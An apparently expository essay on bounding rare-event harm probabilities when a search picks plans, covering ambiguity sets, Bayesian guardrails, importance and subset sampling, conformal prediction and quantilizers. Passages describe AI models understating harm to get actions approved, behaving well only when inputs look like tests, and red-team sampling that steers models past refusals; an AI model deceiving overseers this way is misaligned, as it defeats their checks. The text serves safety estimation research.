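| Kullback-Leibler | r ln r | about 1 in 10^43,000 | 65,000 bar |

The differences come from how fast f grows. With KL divergence, multiplying a tiny probability by ten thousand adds little to the distance, so the set always includes such a tail. When f grows exponentially, large ratios add so much distance that the set excludes them.

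Deo and Murthy proved that KL sets make the optimal plan exponentially more expensive, whatever the radius. The effect appears even at failure probabilities far above one in a million. In a transport problem with five factories and 50 distribution centres, a KL set with a radius of 0.1 raised costs by 33% at 95% reliability and by 120% at 99.2% when demand had a light tail. When demand had a heavy tail, costs rose by 235% and 9,067% at the same two reliability levels.

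Wasserstein sets and sets that fix only the mean and the spread also perform badly. For light tails, the cost of the best plan normally grows like a power of log(1/α), but under these sets it grows at least roughly like a power of 1/α. If the disturbance has an exponential tail and capacity has to grow in proportion to it, tightening the limit α from one in a thousand to one in a million should double the capacity. A planner who knows only the mean and variance has to multiply it by about 30.

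Deo and Murthy give two remedies. The first is to use an f-divergence that grows exponentially, as in the second row of the table. The cost then stays close to that of the true optimum, in that the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1. The second is to fix the distribution of each disturbance and leave only their dependence open. Suppose a schedule can tolerate feed impurity, coolant temperature and valve delay up to certain levels, and each exceeds its level in one run in three million. The chance that at least one does so in a given run is then at most one in a million, however strongly the three are linked. They proved that not knowing this dependence raises the cost by at most a constant factor. The planner still needs to know the tail of each disturbance far beyond the data.

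In *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, Deo (2025) uses extreme value theory to extrapolate the missing tail from a moderately rare level, where the data still suffice, and centres the ambiguity set on the result. The set's divergence function f grows faster than any power, which excludes every tail heavier than the centre's. Deo studies risk measures such as the average loss beyond a high quantile. As that quantile gets more extreme, the ratio of the worst-case value to the true value approaches 1 for light tails, and the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1 for heavy tails. In tests on simulated data, Danish fire losses and stock returns, the method was much less conservative than the standard sets without understating the risk.

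This solves the cost problem by relying on the extrapolation again. If the owners centre such a set on an exponential fit and the true shape parameter is +0.1, the ratio of the two densities grows without limit and f magnifies it. The true tail is then infinitely far from the centre, so no radius is large enough to include it. The same is true of chi-squared and Rényi sets. A KL set with a large enough radius does include the heavier tail, but it includes so much else that the owners could not afford to guard against all of it.

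### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies the worst-case idea to whole theories of how the world works. It compares the situation to a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of the harm probability may be too low if the right member is in the minority, but its highest estimate is always at least as high as the right member's.

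To decide which theories to keep, the planner in the paper ranks them by their *posterior* probability, which combines how plausible each theory was beforehand (its *prior*) with how well it predicted the data. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least a fraction k of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. If k is smaller than δ times that prior, the true theory stays in the set unless its posterior drops that low. With such a k, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory always stays in the set, and so that the highest estimate in the set is always at least the true harm probability.

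This guarantee holds for every action at once, so a planner can search over any number of actions without weakening it. But it requires the true theory to have nonzero prior probability.

A Bayesian set can also contain a hidden failure mode, as long as someone has thought of it. Suppose the owners initially consider two theories of a schedule equally likely: the valve never jams, or it jams in 3 runs per 100,000. Ten thousand runs without a jam lower the odds of the second theory only from 1 to 0.74. It stays in the set, the highest harm estimate is 31 in a million, and the planner rejects the schedule. For 95% confidence, k has to be below 0.025, and the owners would need about 122,000 runs without a jam before the second theory dropped out. Until then the planner would also reject the safe schedules, unless the theories specified which schedules were hot enough to jam the valve. An engineer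 could supply that detail, but it can't be learned from the pressure readings.

The paper tests the rule in a game where more rewarding choices are also more dangerous. An agent chooses among ten levers on a machine, each with its own known pattern of ten features. The more features a lever shares with a hidden pattern, the higher its average reward, but the machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a set limit. Each episode lasts up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes per setting.

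When k was near 1, the set contained little more than the most likely theory, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. When k was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The guarantee is little help in choosing k. All 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires a k below about 0.00005, which is so low that the agent can do almost nothing.

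Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the risk over the whole episode. With a limit of 10% per pull, explosions were frequent even when the guardrail had access to the hidden pattern, because 25 pulls at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

All of this assumes that the harm estimates are honest. If a trained neural network supplies them, it might have picked up goals of its own and understate harm to get certain actions approved. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to bound the chance of that. Their predictor is trained to approximate Bayesian posterior probabilities on a fixed body of data. It is *disinterested* in the sense that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. A guardrail withholds an answer if the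 predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. The predictor estimates an average over theories, whereas the bandit guardrail took the maximum, so the caution has to come from the threshold.

Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the odds of harm beyond a limit even with the guardrail in place:

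P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a group. Given both numbers, the theorem is simple arithmetic, since no group can end up with a dangerous share above C × R.

Bengio and colleagues' main argument is that both numbers are small. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages for each user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction 10^−20,000 of predictors would make them all. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. For C, they argue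 that training does not favor the dangerous predictors, because it never receives a signal about consequences.

Neither number can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem also takes the Bayesian posterior as its standard, so if the data contain no trace of a hazard, a predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still miss the hazard. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

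The reactor falls under that exclusion because one schedule with an understated harm probability is enough to burst the vessel, without any coordination. A disinterested predictor would have no motive to hide the jamming valve, but a planner that used it to evaluate a thousand schedules would still find the ones it got wrong by accident. The theorem also does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

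### Searching for the gaps in the set

An ambiguity set is also a model, and a search can exploit its errors just as it exploits those of a fitted tail. The plant could probably operate under a compromise in which its owners treat every tail as if its shape were +0.2. The standard error of the shape is about 0.1, so this is two standard errors above zero. A schedule that exceeds 14 bar in one run in 100 then passes only if the scale of its excesses is at most 0.23 bar, compared with 0.65 bar under the exponential fit. The plant has to run more gently, but some schedules still pass. Unlike the sets centred on an exponential fit, this bound covers a schedule whose true shape is +0.1.

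The set still does not cover the jamming valve. A schedule with small, well-behaved excesses and a valve that jams in 3 runs per 100,000 would pass with a true harm probability of at least 30 times the limit. The stricter bound may even make the search more likely to choose such a schedule. It penalizes ordinary pressure heavily, so the search favors whatever way of avoiding that pressure loses the least production, and one way is to accept a rare fault that the set does not cover. The insurer that minimized the wrong Value-at-Risk made the same exchange when it replaced everyday variation with sudden losses. A larger radius would help only if it admitted tails with bumps, and sets that large reject every schedule.

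If a trained network computes the worst case, optimization can also exploit the network's errors. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* leaves open how to keep an agent from learning to propose actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong.

The owners therefore have to justify the set with something other than the pressure readings that produced the fit. Physics is sometimes enough. If the ingredients in a batch cannot release enough energy to bring the vessel to 20 bar, even with every valve shut, the probability of harm from overpressure is zero for every tail, whichever schedule the search picks. Maintenance records from thousands of similar valves could also support a tighter upper limit on the jamming rate than ten thousand test runs could. Without such knowledge, any set the owners can justify is so wide that no schedule passes, and they have to choose between shutting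 the plant and narrowing the set on a guess.

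## The case for testing the selected plan itself

The owners need to know the harm probability of only the schedule they will run. They could let the search choose it using whatever estimates are available, then spend most of the testing budget on that schedule alone. The search cannot exploit errors in test runs made after it has chosen. A 95% bound also has to hold for only one schedule, rather than for a thousand at once as the worst-case bound did.

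In the thousand-schedule example, the search almost certainly returns a schedule whose valve jams in 3 runs per 100,000. Testing that schedule for another 100,000 runs would reveal the jam 95% of the time. Testing every schedule that many times before the search would take a thousand times as many runs and still leave a 40% chance of selecting a jam-prone one. If the owners used their actual budget of ten thousand runs on the selected schedule, they would see a jam 26% of the time, compared with 0.3% if they spread those runs over all thousand schedules.

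Showing that a schedule meets the harm limit takes far more runs than finding a jam of this size. The rule of three requires three million runs without a burst. A schedule whose true harm probability is exactly one in a million is within the limit, but it has only a 5% chance of completing them without a burst. Since the search tends to return plans close to the limit, this check would reject almost all the plans it proposed. A schedule would need a true harm probability of about one in a hundred million to pass 97% of the time. The owners would therefore have to give the search a much stricter limit than their own and lose some production.

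Nobody can burst-test a reactor three million times. Memory chip manufacturers face even smaller probabilities, because a chip contains millions of cells and each can be allowed to fail only once in a million to once in a hundred million. Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026) calculate in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* that plain sampling needs about a billion runs to estimate a failure probability of one in ten million to within 10%. Testing the selected plan at such small probabilities therefore requires simulation, and methods that make failures more frequent in the simulator than in reality.

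### Importance sampling

Suppose the owners have a computer model of the reactor that draws each disturbance from a known distribution. They can then use importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues do with language models, and draw the disturbances from another distribution, called the *proposal*, under which harm is common. If f(ξ) is the probability density of a disturbance in normal operation and g(ξ) is its density under the proposal, the estimate from n simulated runs is

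p(x) ≈ (1/n) × Σ h(ξᵢ) × f(ξᵢ)/g(ξᵢ)

where h is 1 if the run ends in a burst and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio f/g is the run's weight. A disturbance that the proposal makes a thousand times more frequent counts as a thousandth of a run.

Suppose the pressure depends on a single disturbance with a standard normal distribution, and the vessel bursts if the disturbance exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million runs. The owners shift the centre of the distribution from 0 to 4.75, so that half of the simulated runs burst. Each burst has a weight of at most about 1 in 80,000, and the average weight of a burst is 2 in a million. Since half of the runs burst, the estimated probability is one in a million, which is correct. With a thousand runs, the standard error is about 7% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need around 180 million runs for the same precision.

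Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

variance = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that end in harm. D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the probabilities of different harmful runs, and it is zero if they all increase by the same factor. In the example, r is one half, so the first term is 1, and the second is about 4.4. A perfect proposal would produce only harmful runs and make each one 1/p times as likely, so constructing it requires knowing p, which is the number the owners want to find.

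### Subset simulation

The owners may not know in advance which disturbances lead to a burst. Subset simulation finds its way there in steps, using the severity score. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

p(x) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

F₁ to F₆ are nested events, each defined by a higher pressure than the last, and F₆ is a burst. If F₁ has a probability of 0.1, and each later event has a probability of 0.1 given the one before it, the probability of a burst is one in a million.

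The owners start with a thousand ordinary simulated runs and keep the hundred with the highest peak pressures. The lowest of these hundred peak pressures becomes the first level. To get more runs above that level, they take a retained run and change its disturbances slightly. An acceptance rule keeps the relative frequencies of the disturbances the same as in normal operation. If the altered run still exceeds the level, it joins the next set, and if not, the old run is counted again. When the set is back to a thousand, the owners keep the top hundred and repeat. Assuming that the exponential tail used earlier, with its scale of 0.65 bar, also holds a little below 14 bar, the levels would be roughly as follows.

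| Stage | Pressure that one run in ten at this stage exceeds | Probability in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 bar | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 14 bar | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 15.5 bar | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 17 bar | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 18.5 bar | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 20 bar | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first stage takes 1,000 runs and each later stage takes 900, for a total of 5,500. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. In practice it is larger because the altered runs resemble the ones they came from. An event ten times rarer needs only one more stage. *SCARCE* (2026), which applies the method to jailbreaks of language models, attributes this to the nested events.

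Both methods produce simulated runs between 17 and 20 bar, where the tail estimate relied only on a fitted curve. If the simulator is accurate in extreme conditions, these runs will reflect any bend in the true tail over that range, which removes the curvature error. The simulator must also be accurate in the conditions that the selected schedule creates, and this concern is one reason for policy-guided tests of code world models. For example, neither method can reveal a jammed relief valve if the simulator doesn't include the valve.

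### A failure region that the sampler misses

Even with a perfect simulator, importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with no visible sign of error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a normally distributed disturbance that causes harm at both extremes, when the proposal distribution covers only one of them.

Suppose the vessel in the example also bursts if the disturbance falls below −4.01, perhaps because very cold cooling water makes the valve stick. This happens in 30 runs per million, so the true harm probability is 31 in a million. The owners don't know about this second failure and still centre their proposal on 4.75. The proposal produces a draw below −4.01, nearly nine standard deviations from its centre, about once in 10¹⁸ draws. Any realistic number of runs will therefore miss the second failure and give an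 estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent standard error of 7% at a thousand runs. More runs reduce the apparent error, but the estimate remains 31 times too low.

The estimate is mathematically unbiased, but only because that one draw in 10¹⁸ would have an enormous weight, and no one will ever see that draw. Arief and colleagues warn that subset simulation and related splitting methods carry the same risk of an unnoticed underestimate, because the altered runs may never cross from one failure region to another.

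Subset simulation can find the jamming valve in stages if the valve sticks a little before it jams. Runs with a slightly sticky valve then reach slightly higher pressures, so the early stages keep them and later stages make the valve stickier. If the valve jams all at once, with no earlier effect on the pressure, the stages don't help, and the 5,500 simulated runs have roughly the same chance of hitting a jam as 5,500 plain ones, about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, the method gives an estimate of one in a million.

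One protection is to broaden the proposal. Buckingham and colleagues mention the simple option of increasing the normal distribution's spread while keeping its centre where it was. With four times the standard deviation, the proposal in the example reaches both failure regions often, and a thousand runs estimate the total of 31 in a million with a standard error of about 18%. But the owners need many more runs if they widen other disturbances in the same way. Each additional disturbance multiplies the number of runs by about 2.9, even if it has nothing to do with the burst, so ten irrelevant disturbances multiply it by around 38,000.

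Arief and colleagues propose an upper bound instead. They use any available method to collect some safe and some harmful runs, then train a classifier to enclose every harmful case, possibly along with some safe ones. They estimate the probability of the whole enclosed set by importance sampling. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high but still valid. The guarantee holds only if pushing any disturbance further in its harmful direction never makes a dangerous run safe. Cooling water that is dangerous both when very hot and when very cold breaks this condition, so in the example above the owners would have to find the second dangerous region some other way.

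### Estimates for language models

For language models, the model chosen for release takes the place of the selected plan. A developer can run it as often as the computing budget allows, without a separate simulator. Most recent work using these methods estimates how often such a model misbehaves, but the estimates differ in what they treat as random.

Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and vary the answer. Their proposal distribution is a *steered* copy of the model, which refuses less often because they partly remove a direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. To keep the importance weights moderate, they can blend the copy's word probabilities with the original model's, or switch to the original model after the first part of the answer. The method matched the plain-sampling estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

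The comparison used only 10,000 plain samples per request, so it provides little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are far lower. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 plain samples could not distinguish from one in 100,000. Another model also classifies the answers as harmful or harmless, and it makes mistakes.

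The estimate for one request is a poor guide to the estimate for another, even when the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates can lead to the optimizer's curse, this time by overstating the risk. The researchers therefore sampled answers directly for the rewordings with the highest estimates, and the results agreed with those estimates. This small post-selection check needed few samples because the probabilities were high.

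Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the proposal. They adjust the original model's parameters to make the event more likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much. Training needs a signal that responds before the event occurs. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal might be the probability of issuing any delete command. Such a signal may include harmless cases, which only waste samples, but if it leaves out some ways of causing the event, the estimate can miss them. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates came within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average, using 128 samples each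 after training. They caution that the importance weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

Training a proposal is also a search, and it tends to settle on the failures that are easiest to find. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate proposal. It generates many answers in parallel with the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activations. Groups that seem more likely to turn harmful get more copies, each with a smaller weight, and common groups get fewer. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping. A poor grouping only raises the variance, but as with the two-sided disturbance, someone with a finite sample may not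 notice. The method also makes no extra copies of an answer that looks harmless until its last few words.

Wu and Hilton (2025) vary the input instead in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always output the most probable next token, and they estimate how often random inputs lead a model to output a particular, very unusual token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and ran about four billion random inputs to obtain reference probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls.

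Two of the methods used importance sampling, which drew more heavily on inputs likely to trigger the token. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimated the probability from its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the token, and for the rarest tokens it often found none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirms on the same data that these estimates are frequently zero. A planner that treated such a zero as no risk would repeat the mistake of relying on a count of harms in a short test.

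Wu and Hilton give an example in which the probability of an output is easy to estimate even though finding an input that triggers it is infeasible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output's probability. The Alignment Research Center is concerned about a model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test and misbehaves extremely rarely. A search for bad inputs would find nothing, while a good estimate of the probability of misbehavior could reveal the problem. Estimating without examples still relies on an assumed distribution, so the estimate is only as good as the assumed tail.

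Parulekar and Liu adapt a relative of subset simulation to the model's activations, starting from a distribution fitted to typical ones. On measures that treat overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method matched or beat the best earlier activation method, but it seriously underestimated the probabilities of some tokens where the fitted distribution had the wrong tail. The earlier method usually overestimated, and it scored better when the measure penalized underestimates heavily. A planner with a harm limit would therefore have reason to prefer the earlier method, even where it was less accurate on the balanced measures.

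*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of subset simulation on current models, covering ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RareTrap, needs only prompts and responses. The severity score is either the length of the response or how much of it repeats, and a response of 20,000 tokens or more counts as harmful. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers, which it can alter in small steps, and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a small separate model.

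For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the first three levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1. About a third of the runs in the last set reached 20,000 tokens. This gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have produced about one response that long for the same effort.

This is a probability over artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures", not rates to expect in use. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded the limit on all 200 of its first prompts, which can hardly be typical of ordinary use. Replacing the small model that supplies the vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50, and for Nemotron-9B the probability of an overlong response fell from 55% to 0.9%. Comparisons between models on the same prompts are still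 meaningful. Eshra and colleagues found good agreement between their estimates and plain sampling in four settings, but they make no claim about accuracy at probabilities too small for plain sampling to estimate.

| Work | What varies | What stays fixed | Rarest events with a usable reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | the answer | one request, in one wording | about 1 in 10,000 |
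| Yang and colleagues | the answer | one prompt | about 1 in a billion |
| Wu and Hilton | random input tokens | the model's choice of the top token | about 1 in a billion |
| Eshra and colleagues | artificial prompts | the way of building prompts | within reach of plain sampling |

None of the four rows covers the mixture of requests that real users send. To check a model against a harm limit in deployment, a developer would need a realistic distribution of requests and a reliable estimate for each. Researchers have verified estimates down to one in a billion only for simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, which they chose because they could estimate the probability independently. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a more general framework, from defining an event to exploring its typical cases. When Yang and colleagues tried its sampling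 method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found no cases.

### When the check becomes part of the search

A post-selection check with 100,000 runs misses a jam-prone schedule 5% of the time. That figure applies to one schedule, but if the check rejects it, the owners will want to submit the next most productive schedule, and then perhaps the one after that.

In the thousand-schedule example, a jam-prone schedule gets through its first 10,000 runs with probability 0.74 and through the check with probability 0.05, so it passes both with probability 0.037. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

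1 − (1 − 0.037)^10 ≈ 0.31

The jam-prone schedules are the most productive, so the owners submit them first and stop at the first one that passes. If they keep resubmitting, they end up running a jam-prone schedule about 31% of the time, even though every check uses fresh runs. The expected harm probability of the schedule they run is about 10 in a million, ten times the limit.

They can correct for this by fixing the number of submissions in advance and splitting the permitted error among them. With ten submissions and a total error of 5%, each check can have at most a 0.5% chance of missing a dangerous schedule. The number of runs each check needs grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

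| Submissions allowed | Permitted error per check | Runs per check to catch the jam | Clean runs per check to support 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100,000 | 3.0 million |
| 3 | 1.7% | 136,000 | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 0.5% | 177,000 | 5.3 million |
| 100 | 0.05% | 253,000 | 7.6 million |

If the owners can't say how many submissions they will need, they can give the first check half of the permitted error, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. At a harm limit of one in a million, each check then needs about 700,000 more clean runs than the one before.

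Reusing one long list of simulated disturbances for every check can be safe if the only feedback to the search is that a schedule failed. Since the process stops at the first pass, the feedback before a third submission is always two failures. The owners could therefore have written down in advance which schedule they would submit third, and splitting the allowed error between the planned submissions covers all of them. The guarantee fails when the feedback includes more, such as the pressures or the disturbance that caused the burst. The search can then adjust the schedule to survive that disturbance, and after enough rounds it may return one that survives every disturbance on the list but few others. An engineer who learns from a failed check that the valve can jam should use that knowledge, but the redesigned schedule then needs a check with new disturbances.

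Testing the selected design on new disturbances can still miss failures if the testing method rarely samples the conditions that cause them. Buckingham and colleagues use importance sampling inside the search for the design with the lowest failure probability, which makes sense when each simulation takes a lot of computation. But such a search can favour a design whose failures lie where the proposal distribution rarely samples, and a final check with the same proposal would miss them again. The owners would do better to check the selected design with a different method, such as a broad proposal if the search used a narrow one, or a modest number of runs without importance sampling.

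### Setting data aside in advance

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) builds this separation into the learning algorithm, which splits the data in two. The algorithm uses the first part for *candidate selection*, where it can search through any number of candidates and even try to predict whether one will pass the later test. It uses the second part for a *safety test*, which calculates a high-confidence upper bound on how badly the one chosen candidate violates the constraint. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of trying another candidate on the same data. The probability of returning a candidate that violates the constraint is then at most the error probability that the user specified, however poor the search was.

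If the reactor's owners set aside 6,000 of their 10,000 runs for the safety test and see no burst, the upper bound on the probability of a burst is 5 in 10,000. That is 500 times the harm limit, so the algorithm would return no schedule. If the owners fitted an exponential tail to the 6,000 readings to get an answer, the test would depend on the same assumption that misled the search. Splitting the data would then not help, for the reason Bastani and colleagues gave.

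Conformal prediction is another way to get a guarantee from held-out data. Suppose a model predicts the peak pressure of each batch, and the owners record the true pressure minus the prediction for 99 batches that the model was not fitted to. They add the 95th smallest of these errors to the prediction for the next batch. The true pressure exceeds this sum at most 5% of the time, whatever the model, as long as the next batch is drawn in the same way as the other 99. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a batch that the search picked because its prediction looked good.

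*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) addresses this problem for proteins and other molecules that researchers design with the help of a fitted model. The model is fitted to past cases and determines which molecule the researchers make next, so the new case depends on the old ones. The paper restores the guarantee, for any regression model, by giving more weight to recorded errors on cases like those the design procedure would have been likely to propose. This requires a procedure that picks designs at random with known probabilities, which a search that always returns the single most productive schedule does not do. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution (and How to Find Them)*, extended the approach to several rounds in which a model's output repeatedly determines what data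 it receives next.

There is also too little data to use these methods at the reactor's harm limit of one in a million. With n recorded errors and a permitted failure rate a, ordinary conformal prediction uses the error whose rank is (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up. When a is one in a million and the owners have fewer than 999,999 recorded errors, this rank is higher than n, and the method gives no finite upper limit on the pressure. Ten thousand runs are enough only for a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the harm limit.

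## The case for limiting the search or refusing the number

The owners can also keep the estimate but change how they use it. They might limit the search, so that errors in the fitted tail have less influence on which schedule they run. More drastically, they might decide that a one-in-a-million figure read off a curve is never enough to allow a schedule.

### Drawing from the top tenth

A *quantilizer* starts from a set of plans that its users already trust, such as the schedules that experienced operators have run for years. It ranks these plans by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in *Quantilizers* (2016) as an alternative to AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the main guarantee. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer,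 which draws from the top tenth, is at most ten times the expected harm from drawing at random from the whole trusted set.

The proof is short. Let D(x) be the probability of drawing plan x from the trusted set, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. The quantilizer drops all the others and divides by q, so that the probabilities add up to one again. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

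Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q

Multiplying both sides by the harm probability p(x), which is never negative, and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(x) p(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x) p(x)

The proof assumes nothing about the tail or about how harm relates to reward, so it holds even if all the dangerous plans are at the top of the ranking. Quantilizers also get the highest expected reward of any rule with this guarantee. A rule that chose some plan x with probability above D(x)/q would break the bound if all the harm came from that plan. Within that limit, expected reward is highest when each plan gets its maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities sum to 1.

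In the thousand-schedule example, suppose the trusted set is the schedules that passed their 10,000 test runs. On average these are 990 safe schedules and 7.4 jam-prone ones, and the jam-prone ones are the most productive. The top tenth contains about 100 schedules, including all 7.4, so the expected harm probability in millionths is

(92.3 × 1 + 7.4 × 31) / 99.7 ≈ 3.2

| Fraction q | Chance of running a jam-prone schedule | Expected harm, in a million | Guaranteed maximum, in a million |
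|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any passing schedule) | 0.7% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 74% | 23 | 122 |
| 0.001 (the maximizer) | nearly 100% | 31 | 1,220 |

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is about a tenth of the maximizer's, but still three times the harm limit. This is an average over draws, so if the owners draw one schedule and keep it permanently, there is a 7% chance that it is 31 times over the limit.

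To guarantee the limit of one in a million with q = 0.1, the owners need a trusted set whose average harm probability is at most one in ten million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million runs without a burst. Their own ten thousand runs, spread over the trusted set, would support a guarantee of only 3 in 1,000. The quantilizer's bound on harm is the trusted set's bound multiplied by 1/q, and the quantilizer adds no evidence of its own. But the evidence for the trusted set can come from ordinary operation. An industry that runs three million batches a year could collect the 30 million runs in ten years, if no vessel burst.

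Searching only a few random candidates gives the same kind of protection. If the owners draw ten schedules at random from the trusted set and run the best, each schedule has ten chances of being drawn, so it is at most ten times as likely to be run as it would be with a single draw. This is why the search over ten random schedules, described earlier, also had an expected harm probability of about 3 in a million.

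Other ways of staying close to a trusted distribution can give much weaker protection. Developers who train language models on human feedback often penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and measure the drift by KL divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from its trusted distribution. Another rule with the same divergence could give a 20% chance to a plan that has a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human demonstrations can pick actions that no demonstrator ever took, and that their losses then have no limit.

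### What a quantilizer gives up

If output varies across the schedules according to a normal distribution, the best of a thousand is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the average, while a draw from the top tenth averages about 1.75. The owners would give up nearly half of what they could gain by searching, and more if a few schedules are far better than the rest.

Repeated choices can weaken the bound. Suppose the hottest schedules are also the most productive, and three batches in a row from the hottest 1% crack the vessel. Random draws from the trusted set would produce such a sequence once in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each batch separately picks a schedule from the hottest 1% one time in ten, so it would produce the sequence once in a thousand, a thousand times as often as random draws. The owners can restore the limit of ten times by ranking whole three-batch sequences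 and drawing from the top tenth, but this yields less product. If each batch carries its own separate risk, the limit stays at ten times without this precaution.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but its stated reward is how far it leans. A conventional learning program trained to maximize this reward made the robot lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest stated reward, out of 3,835 for the hopping task. They beat the maximizer on all three tasks. But imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing on two of the tasks, and on the third only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation.

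The theory predicted a different pattern. The quantilizer's guarantee requires that whatever the stated reward leaves out can only make things worse or improve them by a limited amount. Only one task, a pinball game, met this condition, and imitation did better on it. The trained quantilizers were approximations built from a limited number of demonstrations, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. Harm probabilities meet the condition because a probability can't be negative.

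It is less clear where the trusted set for a powerful AI system would come from. One proposal is to use a language model trained to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer built on such a model gains little, because any power it has beyond the underlying model brings extra danger. The quantilizer also takes a lot of compute to run, since finding one answer in the top thousandth requires about a thousand samples. According to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

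### Staying near the tested plans

A planner can also search just as thoroughly, but only among plans that resemble those already tested. Engineers and biologists face a similar problem when they must choose a design using data from past experiments and cannot run new ones. They train a neural network to predict how good a design is, then adjust the design step by step to raise the prediction. This often produces a design whose quality the network overestimates.

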